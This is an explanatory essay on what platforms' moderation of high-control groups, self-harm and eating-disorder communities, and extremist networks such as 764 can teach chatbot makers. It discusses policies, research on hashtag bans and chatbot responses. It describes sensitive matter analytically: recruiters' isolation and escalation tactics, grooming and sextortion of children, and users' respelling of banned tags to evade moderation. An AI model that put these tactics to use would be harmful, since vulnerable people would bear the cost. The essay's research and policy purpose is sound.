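# What social platforms' moderation of cults, self-harm communities and extremist movements can teach chatbot makers

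## High-control groups, platform moderation and chatbots

Content moderation means deciding what people may post on an online service, who may post and how widely posts spread. For more than a decade, large social platforms including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) have moderated three kinds of community that can seriously harm their members or others. A high-control group, popularly called a cult, governs its members' behaviour, information and relationships and makes it hard to leave. Members of a self-harm community share content about self-injury, suicide or disordered eating and often encourage these behaviours, sometimes while also giving each other real support. An extremist religious movement, such as Islamic State, justifies violence or coercion on religious grounds.

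Some of the people drawn to cults, self-harm communities and extremist movements on social platforms now also use chatbots, products in which a language model converses with a user. Some chatbots are general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and others are companions, sold as a friend, a partner or a character. Their makers have to decide how a chatbot should respond when someone asks about a group that is trying to recruit them, wants company in starving themselves, or tries out an argument for holy war. Social platforms have long made similar decisions, and researchers have measured the effects of some of them. How much of that experience applies to chatbots depends on what the communities are like and on what platforms and chatbot makers each control.

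### From "cult" to "high-control group"

"Cult" was once a neutral technical term in the sociology of religion, used alongside church, sect and denomination. Its present meaning was shaped in large part by Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana where the American preacher Jim Jones and more than 900 followers died by murder and suicide in November 1978. *Religious Movements* (1986), by the sociologist Eileen Barker, reviewed research on the aftermath. Newspapers had mostly treated new religions one at a time, but after Jonestown they tended to group them together as cults, and each became associated with the worst features of the others. In January 1979 a pollster included an invented group in a survey of Washington residents. One in ten claimed to have heard of it, and more than a quarter disapproved of it.

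Scholars of religion had by then begun to write "new religious movement" instead of "cult". Barker explained in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* (2014) that the reason was partly courtesy and partly logic. If a cult is by definition a group that brainwashes and abuses people, nobody can investigate whether a particular cult does so. The newer term is also imperfect, since some of these movements deny being religious and others trace their origins back centuries. Barker's working definition is a religion whose members are mostly first-generation converts. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing* (2020) notes that scholars who use the newer term tend to be sympathetic to the groups, while critics tend to keep "cult".

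A new religious movement in Barker's sense may ask very little of its members, and a high-control group may be old or not religious at all. A committee of the Parliament of Victoria, Australia, which took evidence on wellness programmes and businesses as well as churches, advised against defining "cult" in law. Its report, *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026), focuses instead on how a group treats its members. According to the report, people join a safe group voluntarily and know what they are joining, can voice doubt without punishment or rejection, and can leave without losing family, friends, money or safety. The state government has six months from 29 July 2026 to respond, according to the parliament's page on the *Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults* (2026).

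Doherty (2026), in *Anti-Cultism Down Under*, an opinion piece for the advocacy magazine *Bitter Winter*, calls "coercive high-control group" the old cult stereotype under another label. Doherty also objects that the evidence relied on unhappy former members and a questionnaire that 317 people answered. The objection to the evidence is reasonable when it comes to numbers, because people who volunteer for an inquiry into coercion cannot show how common coercion is. The objection to the label seems weaker, because an outsider can at least try to establish whether members may doubt or leave without judging the group's doctrine. An established church that shuns people who leave would fail this test too, but that may be an advantage, since *Cults and Online Violent Extremism* (Newcombe, Harvey and colleagues, 2023) finds that nobody has ever had a consistent way to tell cultic groups from established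 religions.

### The BITE model and the dispute over mind control

The best-known checklist of controlling conduct is the *BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* by Steven Hassan, an American counsellor who once belonged to the Unification Church (the "Moonies"). BITE stands for behaviour, information, thought and emotion, which a controlling group tries to govern. Hassan's organisation, Freedom of Mind, breaks these down into fifty items.

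Behaviour control covers where members live, whom they see, and their sleep, diet, clothes and money. Information control includes outright deception, keeping members away from critics and having them report on one another. Hassan's thought control category includes loaded language, dividing the world into insiders and outsiders, and techniques for shutting down doubt. Emotional control includes guilt, sudden swings between praise and condemnation, and a dread of what happens to people who leave. A group doesn't have to do all of this, though Hassan regards a few items, including deception, as universal.

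The list is a useful guide to what to look for. Hassan has put questions drawn from it to more than 700 people, and reports that former Mormons and former Jehovah's Witnesses recognise many of the items. It is less reliable as a measuring instrument. Murder and restrictions on leisure get one line each. Prayer, singing and meditation are all listed as ways of stopping thought, so a strict but contented monastery would match a fair number of items. *Putting the New Framework into Practice* (2022), in Psychiatric Times, reports that in statistical tests the four components reduce to nearly one factor, authoritarian control. The components probably help observers sort what they see more than they identify four separate things.

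The larger dispute is over what such a list explains. Hassan based the model on the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance and on the studies of "brainwashing" that Robert Lifton and Margaret Singer began in the 1950s. Psychologists and psychiatrists who wrote about cults in the 1970s and 1980s often also saw membership as something that a group did to a person. Most sociologists disagreed. Barker studied the Unification Church, which Hassan had left, and found that 90 per cent of the people who attended one of its workshops did not join. Most of those who did join left within two years. If the group's techniques overrode people's will, more of them should have joined and stayed.

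*A critique of brainwashing claims*, by the sociologist James Richardson, reports that more than 57,000 young people joined the Children of God over 25 years, but only about 3,000 adult members remained. Richardson also reviewed the founding research, in which Lifton studied 40 people and described 11 in detail, and Edgar Schein studied 15 American civilians whom China had imprisoned. Even with captives, the methods produced little more than outward compliance. Richardson argues that many recruits to new religions wanted to change their lives and used the group to do it. Testimony supporting the brainwashing claims has its own bias. Barker notes that former members whom "deprogrammers" had seized and argued out of their faith gave harsher accounts than those who had left on their own.

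These figures refute the idea that recruiters are irresistible, but the group may still have affected the people who stayed. One in ten is a high proportion for a movement that expects full-time commitment, even if those who came to the workshop were already half interested. A group can also be easy to drift away from in the first year but very hard to leave by the tenth, when a member's spouse, children and savings are all inside it. Drop-out rates among converts also exclude children who grew up in the group and never joined. A definition based on control and difficulty of leaving still holds, because it doesn't depend on how people became members. Moderators and chatbot makers should learn from the sociologists that most people who come into contact with such a group, or ask questions about it, will never belong to it.

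### What the three kinds of community share

People often join high-control groups at a difficult time in their lives. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) followed its report by Newcombe and colleagues with an article on judging the risk that individuals pose, also titled *Cults and Online Violent Extremism* (2023). The article puts more weight on a person's circumstances (isolation, existential distress, no attractive path) than on any weakness of character. The Victorian committee likewise lists bereavement, relocation and the first months of study as times when people are easier to recruit.

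Commitment then grows in steps. Recruiters for high-control groups may ask for a small task first and for money or full-time work later, according to the Parliament of Victoria's *Recruitment methods and impacts of cults and 'organised fringe groups'* (2025). The texts of the Order of Nine Angles, an occult movement with links to neo-Nazi violence, set out a similar progression. According to Newcombe and colleagues, initiates start with ritual, move on to petty crime and only later encounter the suggestion that they harm living beings. In a self-harm community, escalation can happen without anyone planning it. Members compare themselves with one another, and what seemed extreme when they first read it can come to look ordinary.

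Much of this happens in private. Islamic State's recruiters often made contact on open platforms, then moved to encrypted messaging. High-control groups close off channels between members so that people cannot compare bad experiences, and self-harm communities gather in closed groups and private chats. Leaving any of the three is hard. People who leave high-control groups can be shunned by their families, those who leave extremist movements can face threats of violence, and those who leave self-harm communities can lose the only people who seem to understand them.

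The differences matter as much for anyone writing rules. An extremist religious movement has enemies, and much of the harm falls on outsiders. A high-control group usually has a leader or inner circle who benefit from the members' obedience. A self-harm community often has neither enemies nor a leader, and people who encourage others to go further are frequently ill and in danger themselves. Such a community is less like a sect than like what Newcombe and colleagues call an online cultic milieu, a social space without a fixed ideology or charismatic leader. Some groups fit more than one category, such as the 764 network, whose members coerce children into hurting themselves.

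Members of self-harm communities also look after one another. They sit up with someone through a bad night, urge each other to see a doctor, and say things they cannot say at home. A moderator who deletes a thread for encouraging self-injury may also delete a message in it that kept someone from self-injuring. Online contact can also help people leave high-control groups. Inform, the British charity that wrote both GNET pieces, knows of many cases in which people harmed by a group told their stories online, came to understand what had been done to them and formed a new community outside the group.

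Two further facts limit what any online measure can achieve. Most people who gave the Victorian committee personal accounts had entered a group through family or a trusted acquaintance. The committee still regards online recruitment as a growing route and considers existing online safety rules inadequate to address it. GNET also stresses that cultic online spaces rarely lead to violent extremism.

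### The tools on each side

A platform's moderators work mainly with six measures:

- A search block, or hashtag ban, returns no results for a tag or phrase, or hides the posts that carry it.
- Removal takes down a single post, video or comment.
- Suspension shuts an account, for a time or for good, and platforms close whole groups in the same way.
- Down-ranking leaves a post up but keeps it out of recommendations or low in the feed, so that fewer people see it.
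- A warning puts a notice between the user and the material, sometimes with the number of a helpline.
- Counter-messaging shows people drawn to harmful material something that tries to dissuade them.

The maker of a chatbot has a different set:

- Training shapes the model's habits before release, by rewarding some kinds of reply and discouraging others.
- System instructions are standing text that the maker places ahead of each conversation to set how the model should behave.
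- Classifiers are programs that sort messages or whole conversations into categories, such as "at risk" and "not at risk", and can set off the other measures.
- In a refusal, the model declines to give what the user asked for.
- Steering keeps the conversation going but turns it, for instance by questioning a claim or bringing in what a group's former members report.
- Referral directs the person to a helpline, a counsellor or an exit service, which helps people leave high-control groups.
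- An account ban ends the person's access to the product.

A chatbot maker's account ban closely resembles a platform's suspension, and its referral of users to outside help overlaps with a platform's helpline notice. Platforms have no equivalent of model training, because they can't retrain their users.

### Hosting speech and producing it

Platform moderators act on words that users wrote, often after other people have read them, and mostly choose between leaving the words alone, making them harder to find and removing them. A chatbot produces its own side of the conversation, so its maker is responsible for that side from the start and, unlike moderators, can write a better answer. If someone asks whether a group's leader is right that their parents are poisoning their mind, a chatbot can reply with reasons, where a search block would return an empty page.

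Down-ranking and suspension work largely by limiting how many people content reaches, which doesn't help when a chatbot's reply goes to only one person. No other users are in the conversation to report it, argue or offer encouragement, and no fellow members are there to draw the person deeper or shun them for leaving. But there are also no fellow doubters to talk to, and Inform says such people have helped others leave. Anything that draws the person further in must come from their own thoughts, contacts elsewhere or the chatbot's replies, which is why researchers have begun to study radicalisation in closed-loop conversations.

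The contrast between social platforms and chatbots has exceptions. Platforms also carry private messages, where moderators see little. Some companion services let users design characters for other users to talk to, which makes the company partly a host of user content. People also post their chatbot conversations on social platforms, where others can read them.

Chatbot providers also have more control over their product than platforms do. When a platform bans a phrase, the people who used it may reword, open new accounts or go elsewhere. A chatbot's provider can change the model or its system instructions, which alters the chatbot's side of every conversation at once. Users can still rephrase a request or try a competitor, but the chatbot will not adapt to evade the new rule as a community would. This reach also makes mistakes more serious, because a badly drawn rule affects everyone who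 asks that sort of question, including worried parents and students writing essays. Providers do not have this control over copies of open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public for anyone to run or alter.

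## How platforms decide which groups to act against

Before moderators can act, a platform must decide what its rules target. A rule can target speakers, through a list of banned organisations that may not post and that nobody else may promote. It can target content, such as posts that encourage suicide, regardless of who publishes them. It can also target what one person does to another, such as grooming a child or threatening to publish someone's intimate pictures. Large platforms use all three kinds of rule, but none works well for a high-control group that is neither violent nor openly hateful.

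### Lists of banned organisations

Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, sorts the groups it bans into two tiers under its *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy. The top tier holds terrorist, hate and criminal organisations, including any the US government has designated as foreign terrorist organisations or major drug traffickers. The lower tier includes armed groups that fight soldiers rather than civilians, and groups that prepare for or advocate violence but may not yet have committed any. A banned group may not have an account, and nobody else may run one for it, recruit or raise money for it, or defend its violence. People may report on such a group, discuss it neutrally or condemn it, but they have to make their intent clear, or Meta removes the post by default.

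Meta keeps the names of the groups and people it bans secret. *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* says that publishing them would create security and legal risks and help banned groups evade enforcement. The Intercept (2023) reported from internal materials that the list contained thousands of people and groups, including rebel armies and musical acts. It also reported that Meta had admitted internally to removing more speech than it intended. Meta can therefore remove a user's post over an ambiguous remark about a group the user didn't know was banned.

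YouTube also considers designations by governments and international bodies, among other factors, under its *Violent extremist or criminal organizations policy*. It closes any channel whose owner it reasonably believes to be a member of a designated terrorist organisation.

Lists work best against an organisation like Islamic State, which has a name, a flag and official publications, but a name alone doesn't help a moderator recognise a group's posts. In February 2025 the United States designated eight Latin American criminal groups, including six Mexican cartels, as foreign terrorist organisations, and GNET's *Neither Terrorist nor Criminal* (2026) examines what that meant for platforms. Meta puts terrorist and criminal organisations in the same tier but requires a political, religious or ideological aim only for the terrorist label, while a criminal organisation is three or more people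 with a shared name or sign who commit crimes such as homicide, drug trafficking or kidnapping. GNET argues that groups which mix the two can exploit the gap between the definitions, and that platforms should give more weight to what a group does than to its designation.

Under Meta's definitions, a high-control group seldom qualifies for the list. Meta could treat the group as a criminal organisation if its leaders kidnapped someone, but not if they only controlled members' sleep, savings and marriages.

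### Rules about content and rules about behaviour

Content rules cover people who belong to no organisation. TikTok's guidelines, which took effect in September 2025, ban posts that show, promote or give instructions for suicide or self-harm, and posts that promote disordered eating. Discord is a chat service whose communities, called servers, are often private. Its *Violent Extremism Policy Explainer* prohibits users from sharing extremist material even if they have no link to an extremist group.

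Such rules are hard to apply when a post's meaning isn't obvious. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Beyond Extremism* (2026), a report for GNET on networks that pursue violence for its own sake, describes communities held together by a visual style, in-jokes and borrowed symbols. Members may post a swastika to look evil rather than to express Nazi beliefs, and fans of mass killers may talk about a murderer's haircut more than his cause. Keyword filters miss much of this, and they are even less useful against a recruiter's first message, which may only ask a lonely person how they are.

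A behaviour rule can apply to that recruiter, but moderators need more evidence to enforce it. TikTok defines grooming as trying to build a close or trusting relationship with a young person in order to abuse or exploit them later. Moderators have to infer that purpose from a series of messages, many of them private. Discord (2024) permanently removes anyone who grooms or sexually extorts a minor, even on a first offence. It will consider evidence from outside Discord, but someone has to collect and submit it.

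*Escape The Void* (Sivignon, 2026), an article for GNET, finds that current moderation systems mainly detect content rather than behaviour. Sivignon commends Discord for using machine learning on metadata and network dynamics, which can reveal suspicious patterns of contact without relying on what people write. The approach is promising, but a youth worker or a popular gamer may also message dozens of teenagers, so people would have to review whatever the software flags. Another limit is that rules on grooming protect only minors. Adults may give away their money, stop seeing their relatives and obey a teacher, and a moderator would have to judge whether they were pressured or chose to do so.

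### Where cults fit in four platforms' rules

None of the four companies' policies on dangerous groups has a category for cults or coercive control. Meta sorts groups into two tiers based on violence, hate and crime. An older leaked copy of its list of dangerous groups, which The Intercept reviewed, had sections for hate, crime, terrorism, militarised social movements and violent non-state actors. YouTube's policy covers violent extremist and criminal organisations. Discord's policy also covers informal networks and groups with a religious agenda, but only if they tolerate, advocate or use violence.

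The list of topics in TikTok's September 2025 guidelines has no heading for cults. TikTok revised the guidelines in September 2026, but ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, ran an automated comparison and found substantive changes only to the rules on regulated goods.

Some of what high-control groups do breaks other rules. Meta's *Human exploitation* policy covers forced marriage, bonded labour and domestic servitude. TikTok's definition of trafficking includes exploitation through fraud or deception as well as force, and TikTok separately bans emotional abuse of young people. A group that tricked converts into domestic servitude could therefore break both companies' rules. Neither company has a rule about controlling an adult's friendships, sleep, information or doubts, though such control makes up much of Hassan's list.

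Twin Flames Universe is an American business that sells online courses and coaching to people looking for a destined partner. Former members told *Vanity Fair* in 2020, and documentary makers in 2023, that the group had pressed them to cut off relatives, spend heavily on classes and keep pursuing people who had rejected them. The group disputes these accounts.

The group's public videos look like relationship advice in spiritual language. It has no declared violent mission, so it doesn't resemble the groups that Meta or YouTube list. A moderator applying a content rule would find talk of love, healing and commitment, which is common in self-help. The former members say the pressure came in classes, coaching sessions and closed groups, and many of the steps they describe are legal for an adult to take. If a member harassed a former partner, a harassment rule would apply to the member, but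 moderators might never notice the coach who had encouraged it.

A platform would therefore need more than public posts to enforce a rule against coercive control. The Victorian committee's signs of a safe group, such as whether members can voice doubt or leave without losing their families, concern life inside the group. Moderators could assess them only with testimony from current and former members, much as Discord considers outside evidence about grooming. They would also have to guard against reports from rivals and angry relatives who dislike a group, and careless enforcement would probably hurt small religions most. It may be reasonable for platforms to leave coercive control out of their rules, but then they shouldn't treat a group's absence from their lists as a sign that it is safe.

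### The 764 network

Platforms have struggled with 764 even though its conduct is plainly criminal. The network emerged in 2021 from the Com, a loose set of online communities involved in cybercrime, extortion and violence. Its members befriend children, then manipulate and threaten them into producing sexual images, injuring themselves or hurting others. Some victims go on to do the same to other children. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue cites a count of more than 200 arrests in 28 countries between 2020 and 2025. *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), from the American counterterrorism research centre NCITE, reports that the FBI had more than 350 investigations open into 764 and similar groups in December 2025.

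Members use different services for different purposes. They look for children on large open platforms, such as X and Reddit, and in games with young players, such as Roblox. They then try to move the conversation to services suited to private messaging, mainly Discord and Telegram, where they groom and extort the children. They use other services, including TikTok and SoundCloud, to spread propaganda and attract recruits. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue stresses that these divisions are fluid, and that members have used Discord to find victims, groom them and broadcast the abuse. Still, a moderator at one company may see only a friendly stranger, while a moderator at another may see only a disturbing video and not know who the victims are.

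Platforms already have rules against most of the harms linked to these networks. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue compared ten platforms' written rules, as of November 2025, with 17 kinds of harm. All ten banned child sexual abuse material, eight explicitly covered self-harm and six explicitly covered sextortion (extorting someone with sexual images). The comparison is rough. For example, the institute credits Discord with only partial coverage of sextortion, although Discord had named the offence in its March 2024 rules. The institute concludes that the main problem is enforcement, and that conclusion would be stronger if it undercounted the rules.

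The institute calls that enforcement "fragmented and reactive". It expects platforms' policies on terrorism and violent extremism to be of limited use against such networks. It wants companies to enforce their existing rules on child safety, sexual abuse, cybercrime, fake accounts and incitement to violence, with much closer coordination between the teams responsible for each. Some members keep dozens or even hundreds of spare identities, and groups set up backup channels in advance. Sivignon reports that Discord removed 34,000 accounts associated with 764 in 2023. Since one person may hold so many accounts, the figure is better evidence of Discord's effort than of the number of people it stopped. The institute based its judgement on its analysts' monitoring and on written policies. It did not measure how much harmful material each platform removes, so readers can't tell from its findings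 which platform enforces its rules best.

It mainly recommends that platforms stop treating each new group name as another dangerous organisation. Moderators who can recognise grooming, extortion and pressure to self-harm can still recognise them after a network renames itself or splits. This approach seems right for 764, whose members share methods and a style more than a doctrine or a chain of command.

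Canada nevertheless added 764 to its list of terrorist entities, along with Islamic State-Mozambique and two networks that promote neo-Nazi or white supremacist violence, the Government of Canada (2025) announced on 10 December 2025. The legal test, according to the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Regulations Establishing a List of Entities* (2025), is whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that an entity has knowingly carried out, attempted, participated in or facilitated a terrorist activity.

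The official descriptions suggest that a list suits some groups much better than others. The Government of Canada gives about ten other names for Islamic State-Mozambique but none for 764, although Sivignon describes 764 as a shifting network of semi-autonomous cells and splinter groups that have names of their own. A moderator working only from the Canadian entry for 764 would know one name and a general account of what members do.

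A list of offenders is also awkward to apply to children who are both offenders and victims. The Government of Canada's examples include a 14-year-old in Alberta whom police charged with child pornography and explosives offences. If a child has self-harmed under threat and then helped recruit another child, suspending the account may protect others, but it may also end the platform's chance to offer the child help.

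### What lists are still good for

Lists still have advantages. Moderators can check a name against a list quickly and consistently, whereas two moderators may read the same series of messages differently. A government listing also has legal force. CSCB, the Canadian customs brokers' association, notes that anyone holding a listed group's property in Canada must freeze and report it, and that border officials can take the listing into account. Those powers probably matter less against teenagers in chat rooms than against an organisation with assets. But NCITE points out that without a similar designation, US prosecutors have fewer charges available.

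Meta's policy refers to American designations, and YouTube gives American and United Nations lists as examples, so a Canadian listing won't necessarily change how either company treats a group, though each can still act on its own judgement.

Companies can also share lists more easily than suspicions. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry-funded body, runs a database of hashes, digital fingerprints that let one platform recognise a file another has already identified. Grooming patterns have no equivalent fingerprint, and passing private conversations between companies would raise serious privacy problems. Discord's *TCO Report 2026* (2026) describes work with other platforms on emerging threats and best practices, which is more modest than a shared system for tracking coercion.

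Even the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which argues against group-based rules, wants platforms to map violent networks and take them down together. To do that, investigators must, in effect, list the accounts and channels that belong to each network. Platforms would probably do better to use behaviour to decide whether someone has done harm, and lists to pass on what investigators have learned.

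### What chatbot makers have put in writing

Chatbot makers publish usage policies that restrict what customers may do with the product, much as a platform's rules do. Some also publish guidance on how the model should behave, which has no real counterpart on a platform.

The usage policies of OpenAI (October 2025), Anthropic (September 2025) and Google (December 2024) all forbid people to use the products to support terrorism or violent extremism, or to promote or facilitate self-harm. OpenAI and Anthropic also mention disordered eating. The policies mainly set rules about content and conduct rather than lists of banned groups, so a request for violent propaganda can break them even if no government has designated the group involved. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its guidance on model behaviour, distinguishes between discussing extremism and promoting it, roughly as Meta does for its users.

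The companies differ more on manipulation. OpenAI's usage policy forbids customers to manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Google's prohibits harassment, abuse, fraud and other deception. Google DeepMind also added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, but the framework addresses models powerful enough to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, not a recruiter manipulating a newcomer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026) tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Requests for help manipulating somebody else fall outside that rule, and Anthropic wants Claude to judge them by weighing the likely harm.

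None of these documents has a category for high-control groups. OpenAI and Anthropic discuss isolation, but as something a chatbot might cause. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the *Model Spec* on respecting users' real-world ties, and Anthropic's constitution describes fostering isolation as corrosive. Isolation is also one of the main harms of controlling groups, so both companies could easily apply the same thinking to a user who wants to isolate someone else.

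### A recruiter's request and a member's question

Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot for a script to draw a newcomer away from friends and family. Under a list-based rule, the chatbot would refuse only if it knew the recruiter belonged to a banned group. Most high-control groups aren't on any list, and the recruiter needn't name theirs. A content rule might not help, since the script could consist of compliments, invitations and the promise of a new family. A behaviour rule applies immediately, because the recruiter has said what the script is for. OpenAI's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities could cover the request without any mention of cults. The chatbot has an advantage over a platform's moderators, who would see only the friendly messages, if anything.

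The decision is harder if the recruiter calls the script a welcome programme. The model's response then has to depend on what the script would do to the newcomer. Whatever its title, the script would isolate the newcomer if it planned to fill their every evening, discourage them from discussing the group with outsiders or withdraw affection when they miss a meeting. The model can offer to write a warm welcome without these tactics. It also needs to distinguish the recruiter from a novelist, a worried parent or a counsellor who asks how recruiters isolate people, because explaining the technique can help people recognise it.

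A list of groups would be a poor source for answering a member who asks whether their church is a cult. If the church isn't listed, the chatbot might reassure someone whom the church is mistreating. If it is listed, a chatbot that followed Meta's practice of removing ambiguous remarks might refuse to talk to a member who still loves the church but has begun to doubt it. A filter triggered by the word "cult" could also shut that member out.

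A chatbot that judges groups by their behaviour can follow the Victorian committee and ask what happens to people who disagree, whether former members still see their families, and how much leaders control members' money and time.

The chatbot has only one person's account, though, and can't check it. That account could make an ordinary congregation sound sinister if the person is describing a bad month, or make a dangerous group sound kind if they are used to making excuses for its leader. Explaining which answers are worrying and why would be more honest than declaring that the church is or isn't a cult. The chatbot should also be careful about encouraging the member to confront the leaders or leave at once. In a group that punishes doubt, they could lose their home or contact with their children as a result, before they have anywhere else to go.

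## Blocking hashtags and search terms

A hashtag is a word or phrase marked with a # sign that a user adds to a post. The platform turns it into a link, and anyone who follows the link or searches for the tag finds other posts that use it. A tag therefore labels a post and also helps strangers find each other. Platforms ban hashtags mainly to prevent those connections.

Most research on blocking hashtags and search terms concerns pro-eating-disorder communities, which present anorexia or bulimia as a way of life rather than an illness. In February 2012, the Huffington Post published an exposé of Tumblr blogs that promoted extreme thinness. *Beyond the hashtag* (Gerrard, 2018) recounts that Tumblr, Instagram and Pinterest had all announced measures against such material by May. Instagram went further than the other two by blocking all results for some tags.

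### What a hashtag ban changes

Gerrard found that Instagram responded to searches for restricted tags in one of four ways. It showed no posts, showed 36 "top posts" but nothing newer, gave the number of posts with the tag without displaying any, or put a public service notice in front of the results. The set of restricted tags changed from day to day, and none of the three platforms published a full list.

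A ban restricts posting much less. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*, a press release about research at the university, notes that people could still add a banned tag to a post, which stayed on their profile where followers could see it. Gerrard also found that Instagram hadn't blocked the banned terms in its search for people, so accounts with those terms in their names or biographies still came up.

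Blocking a tag's search results doesn't take the tagged posts out of users' feeds, because a separate recommendation system fills those feeds. It predicts what will hold each person's attention, and it can base the prediction on what they watch, save and linger over as well as on tags. To take the posts out of feeds, the platform would also have to down-rank or remove them.

Platforms chose tags despite these gaps because tags were easier to judge than images. Software in the 2010s was poor at judging pictures. Gerrard recalls that when the photo site Flickr introduced automatic labels in 2015, it tagged images of the Dachau concentration camp "jungle gym". Human moderators had only seconds for each post, and the same photograph of a slim woman could be an advertisement for a gym or an encouragement to starve. Moderators could use the tag to tell which it was, but only as long as users kept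 adding it.

### Respelled tags on Instagram

*Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (2016), by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech, was the first large study to measure what users did after Instagram restricted hashtags. It analysed 2.5 million pro-eating-disorder posts from 2011 to 2014, a period that begins before the restrictions and ends well after them. It followed 17 tags that Instagram had either blocked in search or placed behind a warning.

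Users mostly replaced the banned tags with recognisable respellings. According to Georgia Tech, the 17 tags grew into hundreds of variants, with an average of about 40 per tag and 107 for one tag. The variants also became more complex over time, perhaps because users expected Instagram to catch the simple ones or because each new spelling became the starting point for the next.

Chancellor and colleagues then compared the communities that used the variants with those that used the original tags. Participation and support for eating disorders, which the press release describes as likes and comments, were 15 to 30 per cent higher in the communities that used the variants. The other tags on their posts also referred more often to self-harm and expressed more vulnerability.

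Georgia Tech turned this into a causal claim in its press release, writing in the headline that banning words "makes it worse" and in the text that users' new spellings drove up participation. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, suggested how that might happen. Before the ban, a search for a tag returned that tag. Afterwards, the same search brought up dozens of similar terms that Instagram had not restricted, each leading to more material.

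That is possible, but the gap in engagement doesn't show it. People who learn a new spelling are likely to be more committed than people who don't. If casual users left after the ban and committed ones moved to the variants, posts under the variants would attract more likes even if the ban had made nobody more engaged. The same shift in users would also explain why the variants carried more talk of self-harm.

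Timing also complicates the comparison, because the variants came later than the originals. Instagram grew enormously between 2011 and 2014, so a typical post on any subject may have collected more likes in the later years. Engagement per post also doesn't measure how many people were reached. A community can become more intense as it shrinks, which might be worse for the people left in it but better for everyone who never found it.

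Researchers would have to follow the same users from before the ban to after it to separate these explanations, and compare them with users of similar tags that Instagram had not restricted. If the first group's engagement rose by more than the second's, the ban would be a plausible cause. The study has stronger evidence that the communities were still active two years after the restrictions and had replaced the banned vocabulary many times over.

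### Users who leave tags out

Respelling is only one response, and researchers who collect posts by tag miss people who don't use tags. To find them, Gerrard opened a new Instagram account, searched for users rather than tags, and found 96 accounts whose names, biographies or captions concerned eating disorders. She read 1,612 posts from the 74 accounts that were public. On Tumblr she followed topics related to eating disorders, noted 50 blogs that the site then recommended, and read 20 posts from each.

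Only 779 of the 2,612 posts (about 30 per cent) had a hashtag. The share was 35 per cent on Instagram and 22 per cent on Tumblr. Users recognised one another by hints in their profiles and the look of their pictures. Some wrote in their profiles that they weren't promoting anything, which Gerrard reads partly as a message to moderators.

Gerrard thinks that users avoided tags because they knew platforms were watching them. Her count can't establish that, because many people also leave tags off everyday posts, and she didn't compare these users with ordinary accounts. A ban on tags would have missed about 70 per cent of the posts she read, whatever the users' reasons for leaving tags off.

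She also found that the platforms recommended the kind of content their search rules restricted. When she followed the topic "bulimia", Tumblr told her that "all the best things about bulimia" would appear on her dashboard. Pinterest emailed her pictures almost daily, and suggested ideas about death and suicide beside images of thin women. After she saved some posts on Instagram, its Explore page showed her similar ones. She did not post anything or contact anyone on the three platforms.

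Gerrard concludes that blanket bans don't work, but adds that perhaps they aren't meant to, at least for people already in these communities. A blocked search mostly affects curious people searching a well-known tag for the first time. On this view, a ban should be judged by whether fewer newcomers arrive. Neither Gerrard nor Chancellor and colleagues measured that, so their work doesn't rule out that a ban fails with committed members but still protects some people who would otherwise have joined.

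### TikTok's block of #SkinnyTok

Thirteen years after Instagram's bans, TikTok blocked the hashtag #SkinnyTok under pressure from governments. By spring 2025 people had used the tag more than half a million times, often on videos that glorified extreme thinness, according to TRT World's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok after French pressure*. In April Clara Chappaz, the French minister for digital affairs, complained to the European Commission. The Commission began to look into the trend, according to Net Influencer's *TikTok Blocks #SkinnyTok Hashtag After European Pressure Over Harmful Content*.

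Without waiting for the result, Chappaz and other French officials travelled to Dublin to meet TikTok's safety team, with nobody from the Commission present (CADE, *TikTok bans 'SkinnyTok' hashtag worldwide*). On 2 June a TikTok spokesperson said the company had blocked search results for the tag because it had "become linked to unhealthy weight loss content", and Chappaz called the block a "collective victory" (Tubefilter, 2025). TikTok didn't say when it had made the change (The Star, *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok after European regulators raise concerns*, 2025).

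The block applies worldwide. Anyone who searches for the tag now sees, instead of videos, a help screen for users worried about eating, exercise or how they look. According to Net Influencer, the screen has a button that calls the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American charity. Whether such screens help users is a separate question from whether the block reduced how much of the tagged content people saw.

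The evidence on that second question is mostly impressions, with very little measurement. The British eating disorder charity Beat warned at the time that users would find ways round the block and that harmful videos existed outside the tag, according to The Washington Times (2025). Three weeks later, Michigan Public's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok. But content promoting unhealthy eating persists* (2025) reported that such content was still on the platform. A year later, *SkinnyTok* (2026), in the Austrian newspaper Kurier, described the trend as still spreading on social media.

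Olivia Little of Media Matters, an American media watchdog, wrote in *TikTok threw my account down a pro-eating disorder rabbit hole* (January 2026) that TikTok had recommended pro-eating disorder videos to the group's account despite the block. One account is enough to prove that this can happen, but not to show whether it happened more or less often than before June 2025.

In *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (May 2026), Scott Griffiths and two colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed the research. They don't claim to have covered everything, but they report no study of the #SkinnyTok block. A good study would now be difficult. TikTok blocked the tag everywhere at once, so researchers can't compare countries with and without the block. They would need viewing records from before and after the change, which TikTok holds and outsiders can get only from users who agree to share their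 own.

### Feeds that reach people who never search

Limiting what users see by blocking searches is also harder on TikTok than it was on Instagram in 2012, because TikTok opens on the For You page, a stream of videos that its recommendation system picks for each user. Users can watch these videos without searching for anything or following anyone.

*'Falling down the rabbit hole'* (2025), by Tamsin Parnell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with women in Britain aged 18 to 25 who had experienced an eating disorder or disordered eating. The researchers hadn't asked about TikTok's algorithm, but participants kept bringing it up, and one theme in the paper is called "View One, See More". One participant said that after watching a single video she knew she shouldn't, "you just get more and more and more". She had tried telling TikTok that she wasn't interested, but felt that it didn't help.

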